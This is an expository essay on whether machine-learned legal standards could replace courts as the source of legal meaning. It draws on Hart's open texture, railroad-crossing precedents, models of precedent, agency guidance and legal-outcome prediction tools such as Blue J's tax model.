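# Can Machine-Learned Legal Standards Replace Courts as the Source of Legal Meaning?

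## Rules, standards and the question of who gives them meaning

Lawmakers can regulate conduct with rules or standards. A rule specifies the required conduct exactly, as a speed limit does. A standard names only a quality that the conduct must have, requiring "reasonable" care, a "fair" price or a "safe" workplace. A standard means little until someone applies it to facts. Traditionally, courts have done this through adjudication, deciding disputes one at a time after hearing the parties, and regulators have done it by publishing guidance on how they read the laws they administer.

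*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) proposed another way to get from a standard to an answer. A machine-learning model trains on past applications of the standard until it can apply the standard to new facts. That capacity is a learned standard, and its appeal is that a person or a machine can use it before acting, without waiting for a judge. How far it could replace the courts as a source of legal meaning depends on what the courts contribute now, which depends on how much rules and standards leave open.

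### Sixty miles per hour, or a reasonable speed

Nay illustrates the difference between rules and standards with driving. A legislature can order drivers not to exceed 60 miles per hour, or it can order them to drive reasonably. The speed limit is a rule whose content the legislature fixes in advance, so a driver can tell from her speedometer whether she is complying. "Drive reasonably" is a standard. Its content depends on circumstances such as fog, the state of the brakes and the truck ahead, and a court largely settles it afterwards, when it decides whether a particular driver went too fast in those conditions.

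Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act ("ex ante"), and adjudicators give a standard its content afterward ("ex post"). Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, pointed out that the amount of detail is a separate matter. A legislature could enact a table of speed limits, with one for dry roads, another for wet roads and a third for trucks at night, and the table would still be a rule, though a complicated one.

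Rules fail in cases their makers did not foresee. Nay's driver keeps to 60 and reaches the hospital too late to save a passenger's life. Listing every such trip in advance would take far too much work. Standards can fail by leaving people so unsure of what is forbidden that a state may not punish them. In the late 1990s Montana had no numerical limit for daytime driving on its highways. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (1997) held drivers to a speed "no greater than is reasonable and proper under the conditions", which included traffic, brakes, the weight of the vehicle and the state of the surface. In *State v. Stanko* the Montana Supreme Court (1998) held, 4–3, that the part making it a crime to exceed such a speed was void for vagueness. The majority said motorists had no fair warning of when they were driving fast enough to get a ticket, according to the Deseret News'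 *Montana's speed law too vague, court says* (1998). Within months the state had a 75 mph limit on its interstates, day and night, as the Deseret News reported in *Sky no longer the limit on Montanabahn*.

Nay notes that most laws fall somewhere between a pure rule and a pure standard, and California's speed laws combine the two. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 22350* (2024) still forbids any speed "greater than is reasonable or prudent", which is nearly Montana's wording. The state also sets numerical limits, which the Los Angeles County Department of Public Works lists in *Speed Limits* as 65 mph on most highways and 55 on undivided two-lane roads. Some limits are what the code calls prima facie. Under *Vehicle Code section 22351*, a driver who exceeds one of these has broken the law unless she proves that her speed was reasonable in the conditions. A driver below the limit has not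 broken the law unless the other side clearly proves that her speed was unreasonable. The limit therefore determines who has the burden of proof, but the outcome depends on whether the speed was reasonable. Drunk-driving laws in many American states work similarly, in an example Nay takes from the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg. Above a set blood-alcohol level, the court must find the driver intoxicated, and below it the court weighs the evidence.

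Even a numerical rule leaves choices to whoever enforces it. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested this with 52 programmers. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program that used a sensor's record of a car's speed over an hour-long commute to count speed limit violations and issue mock tickets (Practical Ethics, *Strict-ish liability*). The programs issued different numbers of tickets, although every programmer had exact data on the speeds and the limits (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013). The programmers had to decide, for instance, whether to ticket every violation or let small ones pass, because the speed limit did not specify which. Only one was willing to drive on roads policed by their own program, and only after adding a backdoor exemption.

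### Vehicles in the park

Better drafting cannot make a rule settle every case. H. L. A. Hart, the Oxford legal philosopher, explained why in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), using an imagined rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an airplane. Hart argued that the word "vehicle" must have a core of settled meaning, or nobody could communicate by rules, but that around this core is a "penumbra" of cases that share some features with a car and lack others. Logic cannot settle the cases in the penumbra, because deduction can start only after someone has classified the roller skates and taken responsibility for that decision.

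In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of general words open texture and considered ways a drafter might try to remove it. Canons of interpretation, the maxims lawyers use for reading statutes, reduce the doubt, but they also consist of general words and need interpreting themselves. Teaching by example leaves doubt too. If a father takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to watch how one behaves, the boy still has to work out whether it matters which hand his father used, or that the hat went under the seat. Training a model on decided cases leaves the same kind of doubt about which features matter. The drafter could instead fix the word's meaning by picking out certain features of a car and insisting that anything with those features is a vehicle, whatever the circumstances. Hart accepted that this provides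 some certainty. However, it settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark", and the rule then covers things its makers would have wanted to exclude.

A more basic argument concerns the limits of lawmakers and has little to do with language. Lawmakers are "men, not gods", in Hart's phrase. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their own aims are incomplete. A council that bans vehicles from a park has decided that peace there is worth excluding cars and buses, but not whether it is worth disappointing a child with an electric toy car, because that question never came up. Even a skilled drafter cannot write down a choice that nobody has made. When a toy car does turn up, someone makes that choice, and the rule's aim becomes more definite.

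Hart thought that a rule with a few exceptions, such as self-defence in the case of killing, works well where one feature of the conduct nearly always outweighs the rest. Rules are less suited to care on the road. Obeying "stop, look and listen" is almost no burden unless, in Hart's example, a man is bleeding to death in the car. Nay's example of a hospital trip makes the same point some sixty years later.

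Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, thought even the core less secure than this. He imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary talk, yet it is far from obvious that the by-law excludes this one. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) reads the example as a challenge to the idea that language alone fixes the clear cases, because Fuller held that nobody could tell whether a rule applied without understanding its purpose. This is a serious difficulty for any program that merely matches words, but less so for Hart's picture of everyday law, in which most vehicles at the park gate are ordinary cars and nobody sues over them. Schauer recalls that Karl Llewellyn, an American legal realist, thought litigated cases as unrepresentative of disputes in general as homicidal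 mania or sleeping sickness is of normal life. A model trained on court decisions therefore learns from an unusual set of disputes.

Each decision leaves fewer cases in doubt. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), a proposal for legal AI whose reasoning a computer can check, draws on the philosopher John Horty's theory that a precedent (a past decision that later courts must follow or take into account) works by ranking reasons. Suppose a court holds that a moped is a vehicle because the danger its speed poses to pedestrians outweighs the fact that people ride it for fun. A motorized scooter that poses the same danger must then be a vehicle too, and a child's tricycle cannot be one. Heydari and Leowald find this narrowing of doubt reassuring. But if no earlier court has weighed an emergency against any other reason, the ranking doesn't settle whether an ambulance counts as a vehicle,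 and the next court may decide either way. This is Hart's second handicap again, and there is no reason to expect such cases to stop arising.

Legal systems therefore have to let someone make the choices that rules leave open, and Hart described two common arrangements. For an industry, the legislature may tell an agency to work out what a "fair rate" or a "safe system" is, perhaps after hearing arguments for and against. In everyday life, it leaves people to judge for themselves what reasonable care requires, though a court may later rule that they judged wrong.

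### Nay's proposal

In Nay's account, creating a standard requires adjudication, because there is nothing to learn from until judges and regulators have applied it. But an AI that only has to use the standard needs no adjudication. For that purpose, he writes, standards "are learned from past legal application and implemented up front". In a shorter statement, *Aligning AI with Humans by Leveraging Law as Data*, he says the long process of judicial opinion and regulatory guidance can be the AI's starting point.

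In Kaplow's terms, a learned standard would combine the detail of a standard with the timing of a rule. A Montana driver in 1998 could have been given a speed for that road in that weather, though no police officer or judge would have had to accept it. A learned standard also eases the first of Hart's handicaps, ignorance of fact, because a model in the car can measure fog that a legislature would have to foresee. It helps much less with unfinished aims. If no official has yet chosen between the quiet of the park and the child with the toy car, past decisions contain no such choice for the model to learn. The model will still produce an answer based on some resemblance to past cases, and that answer will amount to a new choice that nobody with authority has made.

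### Guiding, predicting and deciding

How much that matters depends on which of three jobs people give the model. The jobs are easy to confuse because the same software could do all of them.

Suppose a self-driving car comes over a hill into fog and slows to 40 because its learned standard rates anything faster as unreasonable. Here the model guides an AI's own conduct. If the car still hits someone, a court can find that 40 was too fast, and the court's finding prevails over the model's rating.

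After the crash, the insurer's lawyer uses the same model to predict how a court would rule on the facts, and bases an offer on the prediction. Nay places his project in the tradition of Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge who held that the duty to keep a contract means a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not. The model's prediction is wrong if the court rules the other way, and nobody would then attribute the error to the court. Prediction therefore still depends on there being a court, even if the model becomes so accurate that a strict follower of Holmes might regard it as all the law there is.

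Suppose finally that there is no hearing and the model's output is itself the ruling on whether the driver is liable. The model is a source of legal meaning only in this role, because in the others its reading of "reasonable" binds no one. Nay disclaims any aim of giving AI "the legitimacy to make or enforce law" and wants to reserve new precedent for human, democratic government. He wants models to learn answers that come ultimately from court opinions or, short of that, from legal experts. The argument that learned standards can replace the courts goes well beyond his proposal.

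Even if a model is used only to guide conduct and predict rulings, it may still replace courts as the source of legal meaning in practice. Hart's careful citizen acts subject to correction by a court, but correction happens only if somebody sues. If most cars drove by one learned standard and most insurers settled claims based on its forecasts, few of these disputes would reach a judge. The model's version of "reasonable" would go uncorrected, and people would plan around it much as they plan around a ruling, without anyone having decided that they should. Tax preparation is a modest precedent. At the conference where Hartzog and Conti presented the speeding experiment, the session's moderator, Harry Surden, observed that the tax-preparation program TurboTax embodies many judgments about what the law requires. By Robohub's account, he added that the US Internal Revenue Service accepts them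 more or less without question.

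## How courts and regulators develop a standard case by case

A court can say what reasonable care requires only when someone brings it a dispute, and most people with a dispute never do. They guess roughly what a judge would decide and settle on that basis. Landes and Posner (1976), in *Legal Precedent*, described the extreme case, a precedent so effective that every dispute it covers ends before trial and no later court cites it. They thought such precedents rare. People go to court when they disagree about the facts or how the law applies to them.

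### Goodman at the crossing

*Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1927, began when a train killed Nathan Goodman at a grade crossing. He had been driving a truck at ten or twelve miles an hour and had slowed to five or six about forty feet from the crossing. A railroad building stood 243 feet up the line, and his widow's side said he had no practical view past it until he was about twenty feet from the first rail. The train was going at least sixty miles an hour. His widow sued in an Ohio court, and the railroad moved the case to federal court, which it could do because the parties came from different states.

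At trial, the jury hears both sides, then decides what happened and whether the driver behaved as a reasonable driver would. It gives no reasons, and its verdict sets no precedent. Under the law of the time, a victim's own carelessness generally defeated the whole claim. The railroad therefore asked the judge to direct a verdict, which would decide the case without the jury on the ground that no reasonable jury could find Goodman careful. The judge refused, the jury found for the widow, and the court of appeals upheld the verdict. The railroad then took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court.

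Appeal courts generally accept the lower court's findings of fact and decide whether it got the law right. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives a simplified account of how a judge decides a legal question. The judge identifies the issue, starts from any rule in a statute or constitution, and looks in the precedents for a pattern that she can extend to the new facts. If the precedents support more than one extension, she chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy. She then gives her reasons, which later judges use when they treat her decision as a precedent.

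Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the Court's opinion in *Goodman*, ruling against the widow. He reasoned that a man who goes onto a railroad track knows that a train will kill him if it comes before he is clear, so he must stop for the train. Holmes added that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of his vehicle, though he will not often have to do more than stop and look. Holmes accepted that juries usually decide what due care requires, but thought that judges should settle a clear standard "once for all".

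That sentence about getting out turned a standard into something close to a rule. A driver approaching a blind crossing in 1928 could know in advance what the law required of him, without guessing how a jury would judge his driving.

The reach of a decision like this depends on the hierarchy of courts. Caputo explains that a court's decisions bind the courts below it and, less strictly, the same court later on. Decisions from a court at the same level are only persuasive, though Landes and Posner observe that a long line of them carries more weight because it pools the responses of many judges to many lawyers' arguments. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), which formalizes these relations for computer models of case law, gives the example that the UK Supreme Court can bind the High Court, but not the reverse. A precedent can also lose its force if a court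 with the power to overrule it does so, or if lawyers show that the judges who decided it disregarded a precedent that bound them, which makes the decision "per incuriam".

### Pokora's ice truck

John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, was driving his truck over a crossing with four tracks. A string of boxcars on the nearest track, a switch track, hid the main line behind it. Pokora stopped, looked and listened without getting out of the truck, heard neither bell nor whistle, and drove on, still listening. A passenger train hit him on the main line at 25 to 30 miles an hour. The trial judge directed a verdict for the railway, and the court of appeals, relying on *Goodman*, affirmed over one dissent.

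In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in an opinion by Benjamin Cardozo. He first explained what *Goodman* had decided. Goodman had eighteen feet of clear space in which he could plainly have seen the train, and he failed to look. That alone defeated his claim, so the Court's remark about getting out of the vehicle was unnecessary to the decision. Lawyers distinguish a case's holding, which can bind later courts, from such remarks, which cannot. Landes and Posner define the holding narrowly, as the smallest rule that explains the outcome, whatever the judge wrote. On that definition, a single case settles very little, and a rule of any breadth needs a series of cases with slightly different facts.

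Pokora's case also had facts that Goodman's lacked. A jury might find that by the time he could see past the boxcars, the front of his truck was already within reach of a train, so stopping again would not have helped. To see sooner, he would have had to get out and walk ahead, and Cardozo considered what might happen if he did. A train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so one that was out of sight when Pokora looked could arrive as he got back behind the wheel. The boxcars might be shunted into the truck if he left it on the switch track, and if he left it near the curb, he would have farther to walk back and whatever he had seen would be out of date. A line of cars was also waiting behind him. An Illinois statute required trains to sound a bell or whistle from at least a quarter of a mile before a crossing, which gave him some reason to trust his ears.

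Pokora also benefited from gaps in the railway's evidence. The railway had to prove that he was careless, but it had not shown exactly how far back he sat in the truck or whether there was a locomotive on the end of the boxcars. If the railway had prepared its case better, the court might have set a different precedent.

Cardozo could also draw on more than six years of experience with Holmes's duty. He wrote that courts do sometimes declare standards of prudent conduct, but that these are "taken over from the facts of life", and in everyday life few drivers get out at crossings. State courts had given the duty only wavering support, though he listed California and Michigan decisions on the other side. The Court "limited" *Goodman* without overruling it, and sent Pokora's claim back because it held that a jury should decide whether he had been careful. Reasonable care at a blind crossing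 was a standard again, and any person or machine that had learned the law from the federal cases between the two decisions would have had to unlearn part of it.

Courts change a standard more abruptly when they overrule a precedent. The Supreme Court did so four years after *Pokora* in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), another case about a man injured by a train. It overruled a precedent nearly a century old and held that federal courts must apply state law to such claims. *Pokora* then became only persuasive authority on the care a driver owed. In Illinois, a victim's carelessness defeated the whole claim until 1981, when the state's highest court held in *Alvis v. Ribar* that it should only reduce the damages. In 1986 the legislature barred plaintiffs who are more than half at fault from recovering anything.

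### How a precedent constrains the next court

On a common account, set out by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, precedent still constrains a court that narrows an earlier rule, as Cardozo narrowed Holmes's duty. The court may narrow the rule only by adding conditions to it, and the narrowed rule must still give the same result in the earlier case. Holmes had written that a driver who relies on hearing no train, and takes no further precaution, does so at his own risk. With the added condition "unless something hid the train until it was too late to stop", the rule still defeats Goodman, on Cardozo's account of the facts, but leaves Pokora's case open.

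Horty (2025), in *The Logic of Precedent*, explains how precedent constrains courts in terms of a ranking of reasons. In his reason model, a case consists of facts that favor one side or the other, an outcome, and the court's reason for the outcome, which is some set of the facts favoring the winner. By deciding the case, the court ranks that reason above every combination of the loser's facts that was present. Any larger set of facts favoring the winner that includes the reason also outranks those combinations. A later court may decide as it likes, as long as it does not reverse an existing ranking.

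Suppose a court at a crossing case must either rule against the driver outright or let a jury decide. In the first case the driver slowed down and heard no signal, which both favor a jury, but he had a clear view of the track and failed to look, which favors the railroad. The court rules for the railroad because he failed to look:

> failed to look despite a clear view > slowed down and heard no signal

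In the second case, boxcars block the driver's view. He too slowed down and heard nothing, and the railroad complains that he did not get out of his vehicle. The first court did not rank any reason against a failure to get out, so the second court is free to rule for either side. If it sends the case to a jury because the driver looked and listened as well as he could from his seat, it ranks that reason above the failure to get out, and later courts must respect both this ranking and the first court's. If the second driver had had a clear view and not looked, the court would have had to rule for the railroad unless he could point to a new fact in his favor, such as a railroad employee waving him across. The court could use that fact to distinguish the case because the first court never weighed it.

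The model also shows where Holmes and Cardozo disagreed, which was over the reason for the decision in *Goodman*. If the reason was that the driver relied on his ears and took no further precaution, Pokora could avoid the same result only by pointing to new facts, such as the traffic behind him and the danger of getting out. Cardozo read the reason more narrowly, as the driver's failure to look when looking would have worked, and Pokora's case did not involve that failure. Someone has to decide what an earlier court's reason was before anyone can rank it.

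In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that it is more helpful to see courts as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons, each responding to its own case, than as making and modifying rules. He also proves that two apparently different models of precedent are equivalent. As Heydari and Leowald explain Horty's view, the accumulated ranking can settle whether an open-textured word applies without the core of settled meaning on which Hart relied.

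Growing precedent will probably narrow open texture only slowly, for two reasons. First, many facts come in degrees. In *Pokora*, the railway argued that the driver could have seen some 130 or 140 feet of track from a point two feet further back. A ranking that treats "a clear view" as either present or absent does not settle whether that was enough. Second, courts contradict one another, whereas Horty's original model assumes a consistent set of precedents. Canavotto drops that assumption in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* and finds that the model still behaves sensibly. This helps a later judge reason from conflicting cases, but it does not establish which of the earlier judges was right.

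### Aging precedents and biased judges

A ranking of reasons is useful only while those reasons still fit current conditions. Landes and Posner treat precedents as capital, like machinery. The stock of past decisions provides information about what the law requires. It depreciates as conditions arise that the judges did not foresee, and new decisions replace the outdated ones.

The ages of the cases that courts cite are a rough measure of how quickly precedents lose their usefulness. In 658 federal appeals decisions from 1974 and 1975, the cited Supreme Court decisions were about 19 years old on average, and those of other courts about ten. The averages differed greatly by subject. Cited Supreme Court decisions averaged about 36 years old in tort and contract cases and ten in civil rights cases, while those of other courts averaged about 16 and four. The measure is rough because an area with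 a recent burst of litigation has mostly young cases to cite, even if the old ones remain useful. Ryan Black and James Spriggs later followed Supreme Court cases as they aged, in *The Citation and Depreciation of US Supreme Court Precedent* (2013), and found that citations to them fell off rather quickly.

Litigants pay for much of the work of replacing old precedents. Pokora and the Wabash Railway hired the lawyers, and every driver and railroad in the country could use the result for free. A machine-learned standard relies on existing precedents without adding new ones, so if people settled more of their disputes by consulting a model, there would be fewer new precedents to replace the old ones as they aged.

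Replacing a precedent does not guarantee a better rule, because judges have biases. Richard Posner suggested that judge-made law tends toward economically efficient rules. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2005), in *The Evolution of Precedent*, examined that idea with a mathematical model. In the model, judges favor one kind of party over another and are reluctant to change a precedent because doing so takes extra work and invites criticism.

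In the model a dog bites a man, and a court must decide whether the owner should pay. The dog's aggressiveness, *a*, runs from 0 to 1, and so does the victim's quietness, *q*, which is low if he provoked the dog. Every combination is equally likely. A leash is worth its cost exactly when *a* + *q* is at least 1, so the owner ought to be liable in those cases and no others. The first court hears only about the dog, and makes owners liable if *a* is at least some threshold *A*. If a wrongly liable owner and a wrongly uncompensated victim count as equal mistakes, the rule is wrong in this share of cases:

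> (*A*² + (1 − *A*)²) / 2

Even the best threshold, one half, gives the wrong result a quarter of the time. A judge who hates dogs sets *A* at 0, which makes every owner pay and gives the wrong result half the time.

A man who kicked the dog comes before a judge who loves dogs. She distinguishes the precedent, holding that it covers only quiet victims, and her bias leads her to set a high threshold for quiet, say a *q* of at least 0.8. On the same assumptions, the law is now wrong in 34 percent of cases. A neutral judge would have chosen 0.5 and reduced the error rate to 25 percent, so her bias added some errors, but taking provocation into account removed more.

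Distinguishing a precedent can also make the law less accurate. Suppose the first judge had sensibly set *A* at one half. If the dog-loving judge then held that owners of dogs below that threshold never pay, and that owners of the rest pay only when *q* is at least 0.8, the error rate would rise from 25 percent to 40. Gennaioli and Shleifer find that distinguishing improves the law on average, as long as changing precedent is not too burdensome for judges. When it is, moderate judges leave a slightly bad rule alone and only extreme judges change it. Overruling does worse in their model because it replaces one threshold with another without adding information, and the law can swing back and forth as the judges change.

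These results are derived from assumptions, without court data, and many lawyers would reject efficiency as the test of good law. Still, the mechanism is easy to recognize in *Pokora*, where Cardozo asked whether getting out of the vehicle would do any good, a question Holmes had not discussed.

### Guidance from regulators

In the United States, an agency can turn a statute's general words into detailed regulations before a dispute arises. It publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to the important ones and issues a final text. A valid regulation binds the public much as a statute does, but the procedure often takes years. Agencies also decide individual disputes, and Landes and Posner count published agency decisions, along with those of courts, among the important sources of specific rules.

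Regulatory guidance is quicker. An agency may issue a bulletin, a manual or a letter answering one company's question, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally lets it do so without inviting comments, but guidance lacks the force of law. The US Department of Labor, for example, wrote in 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers did not fall within an overtime-pay exemption for administrative staff, in 2006 that they did, and in 2010 that they did not. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the department could reverse itself without a comment period. None of the department's guidance bound a court, but an employer who ignored the current version risked an investigation by the department, and that risk is enough to make most employers comply.

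The weight a court gives to agency guidance has long depended on the guidance's quality. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), about whether firefighters at a packing plant should be paid for time spent waiting for alarms, the Supreme Court told judges to consider how thorough, well reasoned and consistent the agency's view was, because these qualities give it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". The Court went further in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), which required courts to accept any reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute by the agency that administered it. That deference applied mainly to regulations and formal decisions, and informal letters usually got only *Skidmore* weight.

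In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court overruled *Chevron*. Herring fishermen had challenged a regulation that made them pay for the government observers on their boats. The majority held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, and may not defer to an agency simply because the text is ambiguous. Judges may still find the agency's view persuasive, as in *Skidmore*. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedents.

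*Loper Bright* has a limited effect on standards because Congress can still give an agency discretion. The majority mentioned statutes that use words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" to leave an agency flexibility. Under such statutes, the court decides how far the discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it, but the agency still makes the choice. Where Congress gave no such discretion, courts now decide what the statute means. If an agency changes its reading, judges no longer have to accept the new one just because it is reasonable, so the law is steadier once a high court has ruled. Until then, appeals courts in different regions may read the same words differently.

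Agency guidance is the closest thing in existing law to a machine-learned standard. It applies general words to particular situations before a dispute arises, and a court may disagree with it. Nay proposes training a model partly on guidance. Such a model would misstate the law if it gave an agency letter the same weight as a Supreme Court holding, or gave every letter the weight it had before 2024.

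### Cost, delay and who can sue

Case-by-case development is hard on the people whose cases develop the law. Holmes measured Goodman's conduct against a duty to get out of his vehicle that the Supreme Court announced only after he died. Pokora had to go through three levels of court to win the chance to put his claim to a jury. The correction did not help any driver whose claim had already been finally rejected under *Goodman*.

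Developing a standard case by case also produces uneven results. In the cases Cardozo collected, a driver in Pennsylvania had to stop at every railroad crossing, however clear the view, while in Iowa or New York the duty to stop depended on the circumstances. Judges differ even when the law is the same, and Gennaioli and Shleifer cite research showing that they give sharply different sentences for the same crime.

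*Evolutionary Interpretation* (Deakin and Markou, 2022) compares the growth of law to natural selection, with a cycle of variation, selection and retention that adapts legal reasoning to its social surroundings. The economists Paul Rubin and George Priest suggested in 1977 that selection might favor efficient rules because people are more likely to litigate over inefficient ones, which gives courts more chances to replace them. But the parties also choose which disputes a court sees. Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that organizations that are often in court, such as insurers, can settle cases likely to set a bad precedent for them and litigate those likely to set a good one. An injured person with a single claim has little reason to turn down a decent offer for the sake of future plaintiffs. Someone whose loss is smaller than a lawyer's fee will usually drop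 the matter, so everyday carelessness that does little damage rarely produces a precedent.

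## How a machine learns a standard from decided cases

Scholars have used earlier court decisions to calculate later ones since at least 1957, when the political scientist Fred Kort took some US Supreme Court cases from one area of law, calculated a numerical value for each fact that had influenced the outcome, and used the values to predict the remaining cases. Eliot (2020), in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, quotes Kort's explanation that he set aside the Court's reasoning and relied only on facts and votes. In 1963 Stuart Nagel tried three statistical methods on 149 civil liberties cases, using punched cards. Later models use more cases and more flexible mathematics, but many still start from a list of facts and an outcome for each case.

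### From facts to a probability

American courts can deny a tax benefit to someone who meets every technical condition for it if the transaction did not really change the taxpayer's economic position. This economic substance doctrine dates to the 1930s, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. The code requires a "meaningful" change in the taxpayer's position and a "substantial" purpose, both apart from federal income tax effects. Blue J's *Economic Substance* notes that the statute defines neither word, so the doctrine is still a standard.

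Blue J is a legal software company run by Benjamin Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto. Alarie and Yan (2022) report in *Chemoil* that the company trained its model of the economic substance doctrine on 250 decided cases. The training data describe each case by 25 facts, such as whether the taxpayer expected a pre-tax profit and whether property changed hands at market value, and record whether the court found economic substance.

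Training such a model means adjusting its internal weights until its probabilities fit the known outcomes. The program calculates a probability for each past case, measures how far off it was, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

> L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ]

N is the number of cases, and Σᵢ adds up the bracket for every case i. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the court found economic substance in case i and 0 if it did not. The model's probability that the court would find economic substance is pᵢ, which depends on the facts of the case and the weights, θ. "Log" is the natural logarithm, which is negative for numbers between 0 and 1, so the minus sign makes the loss positive.

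For each case, one of the two terms in the bracket is zero, because either yᵢ or 1 − yᵢ is zero. If the court found economic substance and the model had given that finding a probability of 0.9, the case adds 0.11 to the sum. A probability of 0.5 would add 0.69, and one of 0.1 would add 2.30, so a confident mistake adds much more than an uncertain prediction.

The formula also determines what the probability means. Suppose ten past cases had identical recorded facts and the courts found economic substance in seven. The model must give all ten the same probability p, so its average loss on them is −[0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)]. The slope of this loss is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7. The loss is therefore lowest when p equals the share of these cases in which courts found economic substance, whether or not those rulings were correct.

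A flexible model can also achieve a low loss by memorizing its training cases, which doesn't help it predict new ones. Developers guard against this by testing the model on cases they kept out of training. Blue J's *Using Machine Learning to Predict Tax Outcomes* describes this out-of-sample testing as one way to evaluate a model's accuracy.

A lawyer can enter the facts of a new case into a trained model, get a probability, and then change one fact to see how much it matters. Alarie did this with *Johnson v. Commissioner*, in which a man leased the color separations for printing stamps, supposedly worth over $280,000. He claimed nearly $50,000 in losses and credits, while his stamps earned $14 in two years. The model put the chance of "no economic substance" at 92 percent. When Alarie changed the facts so that the scheme had real profit potential, the figure fell only to 77 percent. Unnecessary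 transaction costs generally had a stronger influence. Across 50 decisions going back to 2013, they moved the prediction toward "no economic substance" by an average of 12 percent, but the effect ranged from 5 to 20 percent depending on the other facts.

Someone still has to supply the facts, and that can mean answering the legal question in dispute. The fuel company Chemoil sued for more than $6 million in tax credits for mixing alcohol with gasoline. The government replied that Chemoil had merely put a "splash" of gasoline into ethanol to earn the credits. Alarie and Yan entered only the government's version of the facts into Blue J's model, which gave an 83 percent probability that a court would find no economic substance. Chemoil argued, among other things, that a court should count the credits when deciding whether the sales were profitable. Anyone filling in the model's entry for pretax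 profit has to accept or reject that argument first.

According to Markou's *Engineered Autopoiesis* (2026), Abdi Aidid and Alarie's book *The Legal Singularity* (2023) presents the economic substance model as a proof of concept, with accuracy above 90 percent. How impressive that is depends on the number of test cases and on how often the government wins. If the test set were a fifth of the 250 cases, 45 correct answers out of 50 would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent. If the government had won 80 percent of the test cases, a program that always answered "no economic substance" would be right 80 percent of the time. Blue J has also compared the model with three court decisions from 2017 and 2018, one of which covered four transactions. The model agreed with the courts every time, but this is weak evidence because the company chose the examples. Forecasts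 published before a ruling are more convincing, and Blue J has made some. Alarie and Yan recall correctly predicting that an appeals court would accept a coal venture as a genuine partnership even though it was profitable only because of tax credits. However, that is a single success, and it concerned a different legal question.

### Reasonable notice of dismissal

Some legal standards require courts to set a number. A Canadian employer who dismisses a permanent employee without cause must generally give reasonable notice, or pay in its place. In *Bardal v. Globe & Mail* (1960), an Ontario court said that what is reasonable depends on the character of the employment, the length of service, the employee's age and the availability of similar work, given the employee's experience, training and qualifications. The court did not say how much weight each factor should carry, and it said there could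 be no catalogue of notice periods for particular classes of case.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model trained on past awards arrived at this formula:

> months = 1 + 0.6 × (years of service) + 0.1 × (age − 40)

An employee dismissed at 55 after 20 years would get 1 + 12 + 1.5 = 14.5 months. The developer chooses the form of the equation, and training supplies the numbers 1, 0.6 and 0.1. Because the outcome is a quantity, the usual loss is the squared error. If the court had awarded this employee 16 months, the error would be 1.5 months and the loss 2.25.

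In *Predicting Employment Notice Period with Machine Learning* (2020), Dahan, Touboul and colleagues tried this on real awards. Analysts at Queen's University read 1,391 cases from every province except Quebec, which has a separate civil law tradition. For each case they recorded up to fourteen features, including the Bardal factors, and scored matters such as qualifications on a short numerical scale. Awards ranged from one month to about thirty, with a median of ten. Fifteen percent were exactly twelve months, which suggests that judges favour round numbers.

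The researchers fitted their models to 80 percent of the cases and tested them on the rest. Using length of service alone, the best straight line started at about five months and added half a month for each year. It would give the 20-year employee about 15 months. More elaborate models did only a little better:

| Model | Median error in months |
|---|---|
| Length of service, straight line | 2.36 |
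| Length of service, curve | 2.25 |
| All the main factors together | 2.05 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 1.93 |
| Decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) | 1.89 |

Neural networks did much worse, with an average error of 5.9 months, because there were too few cases and the networks memorized them.

A median error of two months is about as large as the differences between courts' awards in cases that look alike in the data. Among non-managerial workers in their forties with similar qualifications and service, awards typically lay 2.4 months from the median. An algorithm cannot predict the part of this variation that depends on facts missing from its data.

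Dahan and colleagues examined 123 cases that their model had mispredicted by four months or more, and found that the judges had explained the exceptional circumstances at length. In one of the worst predictions, a salesman had received 24 months' notice after four years of work because the company had induced him to leave a senior job of 21 years with a promise of promotion, then dismissed him before promoting him. In another, an 88-year-old ritual slaughterer had received two months' notice after thirty years. He had said he meant to retire soon, and the owner of the business was a volunteer for a religious organization. The model had no variable for an employer's promise, and adding one would help only if enough past cases involved such promises.

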